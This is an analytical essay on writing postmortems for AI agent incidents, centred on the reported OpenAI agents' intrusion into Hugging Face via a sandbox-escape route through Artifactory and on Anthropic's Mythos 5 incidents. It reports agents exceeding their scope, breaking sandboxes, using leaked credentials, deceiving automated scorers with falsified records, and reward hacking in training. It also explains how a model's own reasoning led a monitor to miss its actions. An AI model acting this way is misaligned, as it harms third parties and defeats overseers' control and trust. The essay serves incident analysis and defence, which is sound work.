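### METR's two scales

METR rates incidents on two scales that together cover much of what people mean when they ask how bad an agent's intentions were. **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, such as by breaking out of a sandbox, bypassing safeguards, or using resources it was not supposed to have. **Deceptiveness** covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users, erasing records, or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected.

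Rating overreach and deceptiveness separately is useful because an incident can be high on one and low on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so all of them would rate low on deceptiveness despite the damage. The agents at Hugging Face would rate very high on overreach. Their deceptiveness is harder to rate, because they worked hard to fool a scorer but only occasionally tried to fool a person. METR's definition doesn't distinguish between deceiving a scorer and deceiving a person, but a postmortem can add a line for each.

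The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem because it combines how far the agent went with whether it recognised the boundary, and those claims rest on different evidence. Mythos 5 went a long way in the PyPI incident, but its rating would depend on whether one believes its statements about a simulation. It would be better to record how far the agent went first, using server logs and prompts, and then give the evidence on recognition separately. An affected organisation can check for itself how far the agent went.

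METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to finish, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. Its report predates the July intrusion, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own four incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Such a finding belongs in a postmortem because many readers will wonder whether the system had other goals, as long as the author says that investigators looked for them and found none.

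### Rewriting "the model hacked the company to cheat"

"The model hacked the company to cheat" is a fair headline for the Hugging Face incident, but each part needs different evidence. "The model" was two models running as hundreds of agents. "Hacked the company" is documented. "To cheat" attributes an aim to the agents, claims they recognised they were breaking a rule, and suggests concealment.

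| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told the agents to exploit a target program through one specified vulnerability | Wijk and colleagues' account of the instructions | High, though the text is unpublished |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Findings of both companies | Very high |
| They were trying to get passing scores by a prohibited route | Reasoning and several days of consistent behaviour | High |
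| Most were looking for information about the scorer | Primary motive of around 60% in a sample of 100; agents could already generate the flags | Moderate, because nobody checked the labels in detail |
| Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope | Explicit statements in their reasoning | High for "many"; the exact share is unknown |
| They tried to deceive the scorer they imagined | Reasoning, shared tools and some falsified records | Very high |
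| They seldom tried to deceive people | Searches by a model found few examples | Low to moderate, because the searches could have missed some |

The wording of each statement should show what kind of evidence supports it. "The agent's reasoning states that the server was out of scope" reports a record. "The agent recognised that the server was out of scope" is an inference from that record, and is reasonable when the agent's later actions fit. "The agent knew it was doing wrong" adds a moral judgement that no log can establish. If the agent's aim is unclear, an author can still describe what it did. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both describe Mythos 5's actions as "unsanctioned", which places them outside the task without implying a motive.

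A short version for the top of OpenAI's postmortem might read:

> Agents running two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They were trying to get passing scores by a route their instructions prohibited. Most appear to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, and some for solutions. Many stated in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. The agents tried extensively to deceive an automated scorer. We found few attempts to deceive people, but our search may have missed some.

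## Is the model, the sandbox or the organisation the cause, and does blamelessness still apply?

Knowing what the agents were after doesn't explain how they reached Hugging Face, or why nobody at OpenAI stopped them. Some commentators blame the models, others a leaky sandbox, and others the company. These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because people designed the training that shaped the model's habits, and people created or overlooked the sandbox's exits. A postmortem has to trace both to those people's decisions while leaving them willing to talk to the next investigator.

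### What blamelessness protects

A blameless postmortem protects whoever made the mistake because an engineer who expects punishment leaves things out. Promising not to punish a model would gain investigators nothing, because it has no job to lose and has usually written out much of its reasoning before anyone asks what happened.

Part of the argument does carry over to training. If a developer penalises a model for describing misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop describing it but keep doing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs. A team that finds an incriminating passage in a transcript and trains the model not to produce such passages would lose its best evidence about the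 next incident.

Retraining can also serve mainly to reassure people. The psychologist Reason (1997) observed that companies often respond to accidents by writing another procedure or by "blame and train". This relieves anxiety because somebody has visibly acted, but it may not make the next accident less likely. Locking away a misbehaving model could have the same effect. OpenAI had good reasons to shut down its research prototype, but by then agents running a different internal model had already retaken administrator control of Artifactory, using keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

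The engineers who configured the package store and the responders who read the alerts still need protection from blame, because they remember things that no log contains. But blamelessness was never meant to protect the company as a whole. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the early compromises "nothing short of negligence". That is a judgement about an organisation, and a blameless postmortem should give readers enough facts to decide whether it is fair.

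### The rogue model and the open door

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a business's data along with the current backups. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) points out that the hosting company kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, and that people had given the agent broad scope to act and control over its own guardrails. The postmortem, by a writer named Crane, included the agent's "confession", which is gripping to read but doesn't fix how the backups were stored.

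The Hugging Face incident led to a similar argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the message board as the work of several AI "civilizations", and critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts the complaint but defends the metaphor because it helps non-specialists understand what happened. The metaphor may suit a podcast, but Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, is right to prefer the dry style of an air-crash report for a postmortem, because a reader who pictures a civilisation is unlikely to ask who was on duty.

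Haldar also argues that the incident was a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning a problem with how the models behave. Taken too far, this argument leads to the opposite mistake: a postmortem that reports only that somebody left a security gap, without explaining why the agent exploited it or what its training had taught it about such gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up Anthropic's incidents this way: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." The September assessment it was covering gives pages of reasons to doubt that the model believed it.

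### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic had started close to that view in July, when it judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It cited the mistaken prompt and the newest model's decision to stop. It did say that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that the model needed more training, but most of the fixes it listed concerned containment, such as checking transcripts continuously and vetting contractors more rigorously.

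Anthropic also invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This was considerate towards Irregular, but a company can accept all the responsibility and still misidentify the cause.

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment failures. In September, it named the alignment failures as recklessness and biased reasoning. The biased reasoning was the bias towards carrying on that Anthropic's tests had found in Mythos 5. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both alignment failures in earlier models.

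The best evidence against blaming containment alone comes from outside these four cases. The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. Anthropic's simulations also suggest that the model matters. On the same set of coding tasks, which an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 59% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in none.

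Training seems to explain some of the difference. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models attacked in any. This shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more likely to carry out that kind of attack. It doesn't establish what caused the July intrusion, because the simulated exploits were easy and the models tested were not OpenAI's.

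The most useful passage for anyone writing a postmortem describes how Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Staff were unsure of the quality of these exercises and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so it was released. Anthropic now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a checkpoint trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

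Nobody can show that the first version would have left PyPI alone, and Anthropic found no single root cause. But the passage explains, without naming anyone, what the staff knew, what they were trading off and why they chose as they did. Writing only that "the model was misaligned" would have left all of this out.

Anthropic still believes, probably rightly, that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. This matters less than it seems to, because many agents can't work in one. The haulage company's agent needed to download components, so its operator has to rely partly on how the model behaves when a connection is open.

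### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't specify which team this was or whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for a way to connect. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

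On 5 July, the day after Artifactory's outage, responders found an unauthorised user account, plug-ins that could run commands, and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about as part of the rebuild. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed, which probably made the fix look effective. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

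By OpenAI's account, the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board. Yet one team had seen an agent using it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Both times, the information failed to reach the people who needed it before the restart. This is the most important organisational finding in the report, but OpenAI leaves readers to piece it together. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* slightly overstates the company's knowledge by writing that OpenAI "knew in late May", when one team knew some of it.

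OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter summary, published the same day, that they "should have". The change from "could" to "should" turns a possible different outcome into a failure to meet a standard. The next question is whether that standard existed on 27 June or only became obvious later.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns in *The Hindsight Bias* that people who ask "How could they not have noticed?" are reacting to the failure and haven't yet begun to understand it. RoSPA's *Accident and incident investigation* adds that the "five whys" method, in which investigators keep asking why until they reach a root cause, can make this worse. An investigator who asks why agents reached Hugging Face finds that the evaluations were running. Asking why they were running leads to the on-call staff who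 had advised against stopping them, so the investigator has someone to blame after two questions.

A port sweep is normal in a test of hacking skills, so the alert on 27 June may have looked like the test working as planned. It is harder to understand why the responders weren't more worried once they knew that agents were using the package store to reach other machines. Only the people on duty can explain that, which is the practical reason for treating them well.

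### Naming the authority without naming the person

A postmortem can easily leave out names, but if it also leaves out roles, readers can't tell who could have acted. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run, but not whom they advised or who made the decision. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff "determined" that the run could continue, and in The Next Web's version they "decided". OpenAI's vague wording may have been meant to protect individuals, but it led journalists to attribute the whole decision to the most junior people in the account.

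The description of the restart is even vaguer. "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" mentions no person, although somebody must have approved the restart or at least had the power to prevent it.

For each decision, a postmortem should give the role of the person who made it, what that person knew, what the rules required, and who else had the authority to decide differently. OpenAI's entry for 27 June might read as follows, with square brackets around the facts it hasn't published:

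> The on-call security responder traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and advised [role] that the run did not need to stop. The responder knew that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other machines. The responder [knew / did not know] that another team had seen disallowed internet access in May. Company rules [required / did not require] a stop in these circumstances. [Role] had the authority to stop the run and [received / did not receive] this information.

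The entry doesn't give the public a name to attack, and it makes senior staff visible as well as junior ones. But colleagues will probably still recognise the responder, so a company also has to keep its promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable judgement.

### Applying STAMP to the incident

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method for analysing accidents without looking for a single root cause. It treats safety as a control problem. A **controller**, which can be a person, a team or a program, acts to keep a process within safe limits, relying on feedback and a picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the controller's action is missing, wrong, late or cut short, often because the feedback was poor or the picture was out of date.

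CAST is the version of the method used after an accident. Investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). *AUDITA* (2026) describes CAST as deliberately blame-free, because investigators use it to find out why and how an accident happened instead of who was to blame.

The investigator starts with the limit that the system was supposed to maintain. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a suitable one, which is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. OpenAI broke this limit when it ran an unusually persistent model, with a large budget, in a sandbox based on an earlier understanding of the threat. The investigator then examines each controller in turn.

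Training controls what the model tends to do, and its feedback is the reward. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It was rewarded for completing the task, so training reinforced behaviour that OpenAI needed it to discourage.

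**The network rules** blocked direct connections and allowed requests to Artifactory. They relied on the assumption that a package store would only fetch packages.

**The research team** running the evaluation could presumably stop it. But OpenAI's automated chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, so the team lacked the feedback that would have shown the agents' plans most clearly.

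**The security responders** could see a scan on the network and trace its source, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they were reading the agents' reasoning in June.

The leaders of the July response saw a compromised piece of software and had it repaired, which was the right action for the problem they thought they had. They didn't know that the agents had been cooperating for weeks and would look for another way in.

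In each of these failures, information about the agents' behaviour existed, but it went to people who were dealing with a network fault. OpenAI comes close to this conclusion when it writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories. An investigator looking for the root cause would more likely have stopped at the flaw in Artifactory.

STAMP has weaknesses here. Its diagrams usually show a fairly stable hierarchy, but these agents took over part of the system meant to contain them. After 26 June, Artifactory was both a safeguard and something the agents controlled, so an investigator would need a separate diagram for each stage. STAMP also doesn't measure how much each failure contributed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cautions that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every path to a loss of control.

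### Matching each cause to a fix and a test

The failures also form a rough chain from training to escalation. OpenAI has announced a fix for nearly every link but has published much less about how it will check whether the fixes work. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the fixes because they had agreed with OpenAI that its safeguards and remediation were out of scope. The table adds some of Anthropic's fixes and suggests a test for each link.

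| Link | What went wrong | Corrective action | Test that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Agents earned rewards for breaking into their surroundings | OpenAI is adding graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded | Train two copies from one checkpoint, with and without the change, and compare them on tasks that neither has seen |
| Task design | Many tasks were probably impossible, and agents had no safe way to give up | Anthropic asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable; OpenAI will reward agents for stopping when it isn't | Mix in tasks known to be impossible. Count how many agents stop and report, and how many wrongly abandon solvable tasks |
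| Scaffold | Production prompts and checks were off | Anthropic wants prompts to state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") | Run one checkpoint on the same tasks, changing only the prompt and then only the scaffold |
| Containment | A permitted service led to the internet | OpenAI is adding separate network barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster | Task the strongest available model with escaping, inside a second sealed sandbox, and repeat after every change |
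| Monitoring | Nothing was reading the agents' reasoning during the run | OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tool-using training and evaluations of its more capable models | Plant realistic violations in ordinary runs. Publish the share caught and the number of false alarms |
| Escalation | Warnings did not lead anyone to stop the run | OpenAI is defining who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Replay the 27 June alert to staff who aren't expecting it, and time how long they take to pause the run |

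The containment test has to be demanding because a few failed attempts don't prove that a system is contained. The rebuilt store blocked three connection attempts on 6 July, but agents succeeded about 35 hours later.

A good test can also show that a fix doesn't work. Anthropic checked whether the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have blocked the actions in its incidents. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The two higher figures are more believable because Anthropic also published the low one.

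The training fix is the hardest to check. A developer can show that a new model behaves better in a simulation, but the model may recognise the simulation and behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic's worry about laziness was also reasonable, since a model that gives up on every difficult task would pass a test of only impossible tasks.

### Would the new monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI's most reassuring statement is that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

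The first leak from a Hugging Face server came about 60 hours after the new message board's first entry. Because the agents were so frank in their reasoning, a monitoring system could plausibly have paged someone by the morning of 10 July without being very sensitive.

But the test was not fair. OpenAI writes that, when it reviewed old transcripts, it had improved its monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on much the same events it had used to improve it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged someone about every hacking evaluation would have caught this one too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

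Anthropic's offline monitor would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, the rate rose to about 50%. For the internal research model, however, the monitor detected a problem only when the reasoning was included. An operator should probably run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

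A more basic problem is that alerting staff doesn't by itself stop an agent. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached OpenAI's staff. They investigated, correctly identified the source, and advised letting the run continue. An extra day's warning in July would have helped only if the responders had decided differently.

OpenAI's new rule is meant to change that decision. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because it makes pausing the default. The 27 June alert was genuine, so staff would have been expected to pause the activity if the system had rated the alert severe enough. That rating is now the weak point, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report.

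The rule may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 11 July the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board just 26 minutes after the first leaked file. A one-hour response would have been too slow for an alarm that day, though fast enough for one on 8 July. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a run automatically if nobody responds.

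OpenAI could settle much of this by freezing the monitor and running it on a full week of ordinary evaluations and on transcripts from an incident not used to design it. It could then publish the time and severity of the first alert and the number of false alerts. Until it does, a careful writer would say in the postmortem that the monitor flags the July activity in retrospect, and that nobody outside the company has checked whether it would have led anyone to stop the run.

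## How should the developer and the affected organisation coordinate?

A company whose servers an AI agent has entered can see what the agent did on its machines, but not the prompt, the model's reasoning or even the model's name. The developer has all three, but may not know whose servers the agent entered, what it damaged there, or whether the owner has noticed.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July shows how little a victim can work out alone. Its staff considered whether the intruder was a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but they did not mention that a developer might be testing its own models.

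### The contacts between 16 and 21 July

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police when it published that notice. It gave an email address for anyone with concerns and promised to contact affected parties directly.

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer. According to its technical report, OpenAI wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the inquiry to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

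At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They also found that agents had been keeping files in someone's account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face about replacing credentials they had found in that account. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the storage account. A credential can match by coincidence, since two intruders may find the same leaked password, but the three matches together left little doubt that the intruder was the same. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

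The announcement came quickly, one day after the match, but the match could perhaps have come sooner. By 16 July, Hugging Face's analysts had extracted "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as addresses and account names that other organisations can look for in their own logs, but the notice doesn't list any. If the hostname was among them and Hugging Face had sent it to OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server two days before agents took administrator control of its research cluster. But neither company has published when Hugging Face found the hostname, and OpenAI's inquiry may have gone to customer-facing staff who knew little about the investigation.

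### Two timelines of the same intrusion

Later accounts show that the agents got in by using exposed credentials to upload datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. On 21 July the companies seemed to disagree because each had described a different part of this route. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* contrasted OpenAI's version, with stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, with Hugging Face's, which started with a malicious dataset.

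Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July, counts actions, while OpenAI's table of dated events, published a month later, counts results such as 41 workers and four code repositories and gives no total for actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures of 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. These figures cover only the actions Hugging Face's staff could recover, largely from one outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the real number is probably higher.

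Hugging Face's timeline begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, with the first action its staff recovered, while OpenAI's report goes back to the spring. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository and run a relay on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion. Hugging Face would still want to know that agents were using its users' tokens more than six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI doesn't give the date it told the company.

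One conflict is over when agents gained full control of the outside machine. Hugging Face reports agents running commands with full control from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts the first code running there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. The earlier time is more likely to be right because Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, and OpenAI's own table shows an agent posting instructions for breaking into it at 03:32. OpenAI's entry may mark the first case its investigators could confirm.

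The two companies' accounts also seem to conflict on source code. In noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI's report includes the modified repository and the draft proposal of 13 July, which was later closed and its branch deleted. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, words Hugging Face's finding more narrowly, as no unauthorised change that *shipped*. Both companies agree on that, and it is mostly what customers need to know. A security team deciding whether to inspect its own copy of the code would also want to know about the modified repository and the draft proposal.

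Other statements look contradictory but are compatible. Hugging Face ruled out bulk extraction from one internal database, while OpenAI describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud storage on 13 July. A journalist who quoted only one of these statements would mislead readers.

### Corrections

Both companies changed their accounts after publication. OpenAI mainly corrected its description of the research prototype. Hugging Face clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its own systems. It also withdrew a suggestion that the agents had compromised Modal, which hosted the outside machine. It now says only that the names and files of the five customer datasets the agents read "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks.

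A correction needs a date, the old wording and the new wording, because readers who have already copied a statement seldom go back to check it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its post about Modal on 29 July, while Dubach dates a wider correction, which also covered Modal, to 30 July. It is unclear whether these were one edit or two. The summary by noze still describes the five datasets as holding solutions, a claim Hugging Face has dropped.

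A correction that doesn't identify the errors is hardly better than none. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* notes that OpenAI told Reuters its report on the delay contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

Dubach labels claims about the incident as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. When two organisations are investigating, the timeline also has to show whether they agree. Part of a joint version might look like this, with times in UTC:

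| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent first uses an exposed Hugging Face token | Before its timeline starts | 13 May | One source only |
| First full control of the outside machine | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 | Conflict |
| First entry to Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 11 July; first leaked file at 04:38 | Agreed |
| End of the intrusion | 13 July; last recovered action at 14:14 | 13 July | Agreed |
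| Changes to private source code | No unauthorised commits or branches found | One repository modified; draft proposal closed and branch deleted | Conflict, perhaps only in wording |
| Modal's part | Platform not compromised | A customer's application exploited; platform not compromised | Revised by Hugging Face on 29 or 30 July; now agreed |
| Customer datasets read | Five, apparently connected with the benchmarks | Private benchmark files | Revised by Hugging Face, which first called them solutions |

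The rows that show conflicts are the most useful, because investigators can use them to decide which logs to compare next. Someone should take responsibility for each conflict and give a date for resolving it.

### Who else needed to know?

OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the first flaw on 6 July, a day after responders found the compromise and five days before agents entered Hugging Face. It later reported more flaws and helped JFrog reproduce them and test the repairs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for one Artifactory release. OpenAI left the product's name out of its first announcement and added it a week later. That was sensible, because naming software before its maker has a repair ready tells other attackers where to look.

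At Modal, the agents exploited a customer's application that was connected to the internet without protection. Forlini describes early reports that the agent had accessed Modal's own systems, which shows how easily people can blame a service for a customer's mistake. According to Dubach, an unknown third party set up the application, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved. Modal was probably the only company that could identify the customer, so the developer had to ask Modal to pass on the notice.

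Organization 1 was in a similar position. Agents had found one of its users' credentials in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI found no effect on the organisation beyond that one account, which is a fair reason not to name the organisation. But the account's owner needed a warning too. In July, OpenAI promised to notify "service owners", but it's unclear whether account holders were also told.

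When a contractor runs the test, the coordination also involves the contractor. Irregular had the records of its test machines, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each had a model. Irregular was therefore best placed to work out whether models from different developers had entered the same company, and to send that company one notice instead of three. A contract for this kind of testing should specify who contacts the affected organisation first.

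Anthropic's July cases suggest that an affected organisation may never learn of an intrusion unless the developer tells it. Neither of the organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed one.

A developer can also be slow to notify affected organisations after it learns of an incident. OpenAI discovered in mid-August that its models had accessed four Australian government websites during training in June. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The delays ranged from nearly four weeks to nearly six.

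In the first and most serious of these, a model trying to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria broke into the Medicare statistics service. It ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind. With an earlier warning, Services Australia could have been replacing those credentials in August. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have given a warning earlier.

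OpenAI told JFrog within about a day and Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but the Australian agencies waited for weeks. OpenAI's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* suggests a reason. OpenAI followed "a traditional security incident response playbook" for Hugging Face, but it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in research publications. A research team that finds strange behaviour in an old transcript may not think of it as a break-in at another organisation. The workload probably mattered too, because OpenAI was reviewing a huge number of old runs, whereas Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the incident when OpenAI made the connection.

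By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI started with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. That order is reasonable, as long as the developer doesn't hold back the later notices until it has finished investigating the first cases.

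### A sequence for sharing information

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair (commonly up to ninety days), and then publishes. The same order works for intrusions by AI agents, but the steps need to happen faster, because a stolen password that still works can't be left for weeks the way a flaw nobody else has found often can. The developer shouldn't decide alone when to publish, because its own model did the damage, so it has more to lose than an outside researcher.

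The other useful borrowing is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender marks each message to show how far the recipient may pass it on:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, if they need to know. **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** leaves out the clients.
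- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** puts no limit on sharing.

The first step is to have a contact point before any incident occurs. Many organisations publish a security address on their websites, often in a standard file called security.txt. A developer should staff its own contact point day and night, and test that messages sent there reach the investigators. Inquiries that arrive through customer support should also be passed to them, since the lack of such a handoff may be the only reason OpenAI and Hugging Face were not in contact on 17 July.

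The developer should next notify the affected organisation, within hours of a reasonable suspicion, even if it isn't certain. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's position is that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. This rule is helpful if it makes staff readier to send notices, but each notice should still separate what the developer has confirmed from what it is guessing.

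In the invented case, the supplier noticed the login first and telephoned the haulage company. A reply that afternoon might read:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. An AI agent repairing our software logged in to your file server on Tuesday at 21:14 UTC, using the account "maps-contractor". Nobody here instructed it to. The run has ended, and we know of no later logins. Please disable the account and keep all server logs from Tuesday onwards. Our transcript shows the agent copying one library, but we have not established whether it copied anything else. We have asked the model's developer to preserve its records. Please send us the times and addresses you have. Our incident lead is available at any hour on the number below.

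The two sides then exchange indicators. They need a common clock, and they should never send a working credential when a hash will do, because matching hashes show that both have the same credential. The developer may also be able to share information that helps the organisation decode its logs. According to noze, Hugging Face's first scan of its logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic, and its staff had to reproduce the encoding key to find the rest. OpenAI's transcripts probably contained that key. Sending it under TLP:RED could have saved Hugging Face a good deal of work and reduced the risk of missing a stolen secret and so leaving it unreplaced.

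Before publishing, each side should ask the other organisations involved whether it may name them, and should not treat silence as consent. One organisation's refusal to be named should not stop another from warning its own users. If a storage service declines, for example, the developer can call it "a storage service" while the service notifies its customers privately. An affected organisation must also remain free to name the developer. Otherwise the developer could withhold useful evidence unless the organisation agreed to keep quiet.

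The last step is to publish at TLP:CLEAR. A few days before publishing, each organisation should send the other its draft, for factual corrections only. OpenAI and Hugging Face did some of this in July, when OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The two organisations can publish separate analyses and still attach a shared timeline that shows where their accounts conflict.

### Lawyers, police and secrecy

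Any detail a developer hands over could turn up in a lawsuit. Schneier asked in August why OpenAI was not facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. OpenAI's outside lawyers worked with experts retained to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. In the United States, this arrangement can help keep the experts' analysis out of court, but it doesn't generally protect the underlying facts. A developer can therefore send times, addresses and commands while its lawyers hold back opinions about fault. A short written agreement could state that the developer admits nothing by sharing facts and that the affected organisation keeps all its claims.

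The two sides may also do business with each other. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, and after the incident it gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer security restrictions. Nothing suggests that this softened Hugging Face's account, but a postmortem should mention such arrangements so that readers can judge whether they influenced it.

Hugging Face went to the police before it had a suspect. Five days later the suspect was OpenAI, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and Forlini could not establish whether or when the company had contacted the FBI. Withdrawing a complaint doesn't necessarily end an inquiry, because prosecutors usually decide whether to continue. An affected organisation should tell the police as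 soon as it learns who ran the agent. If the police ask it to delay publication, it should ask which facts to withhold and until when, and still warn anyone who has to change a password. The postmortem can include the date of the police report and whether an inquiry is open, if the police allow it.

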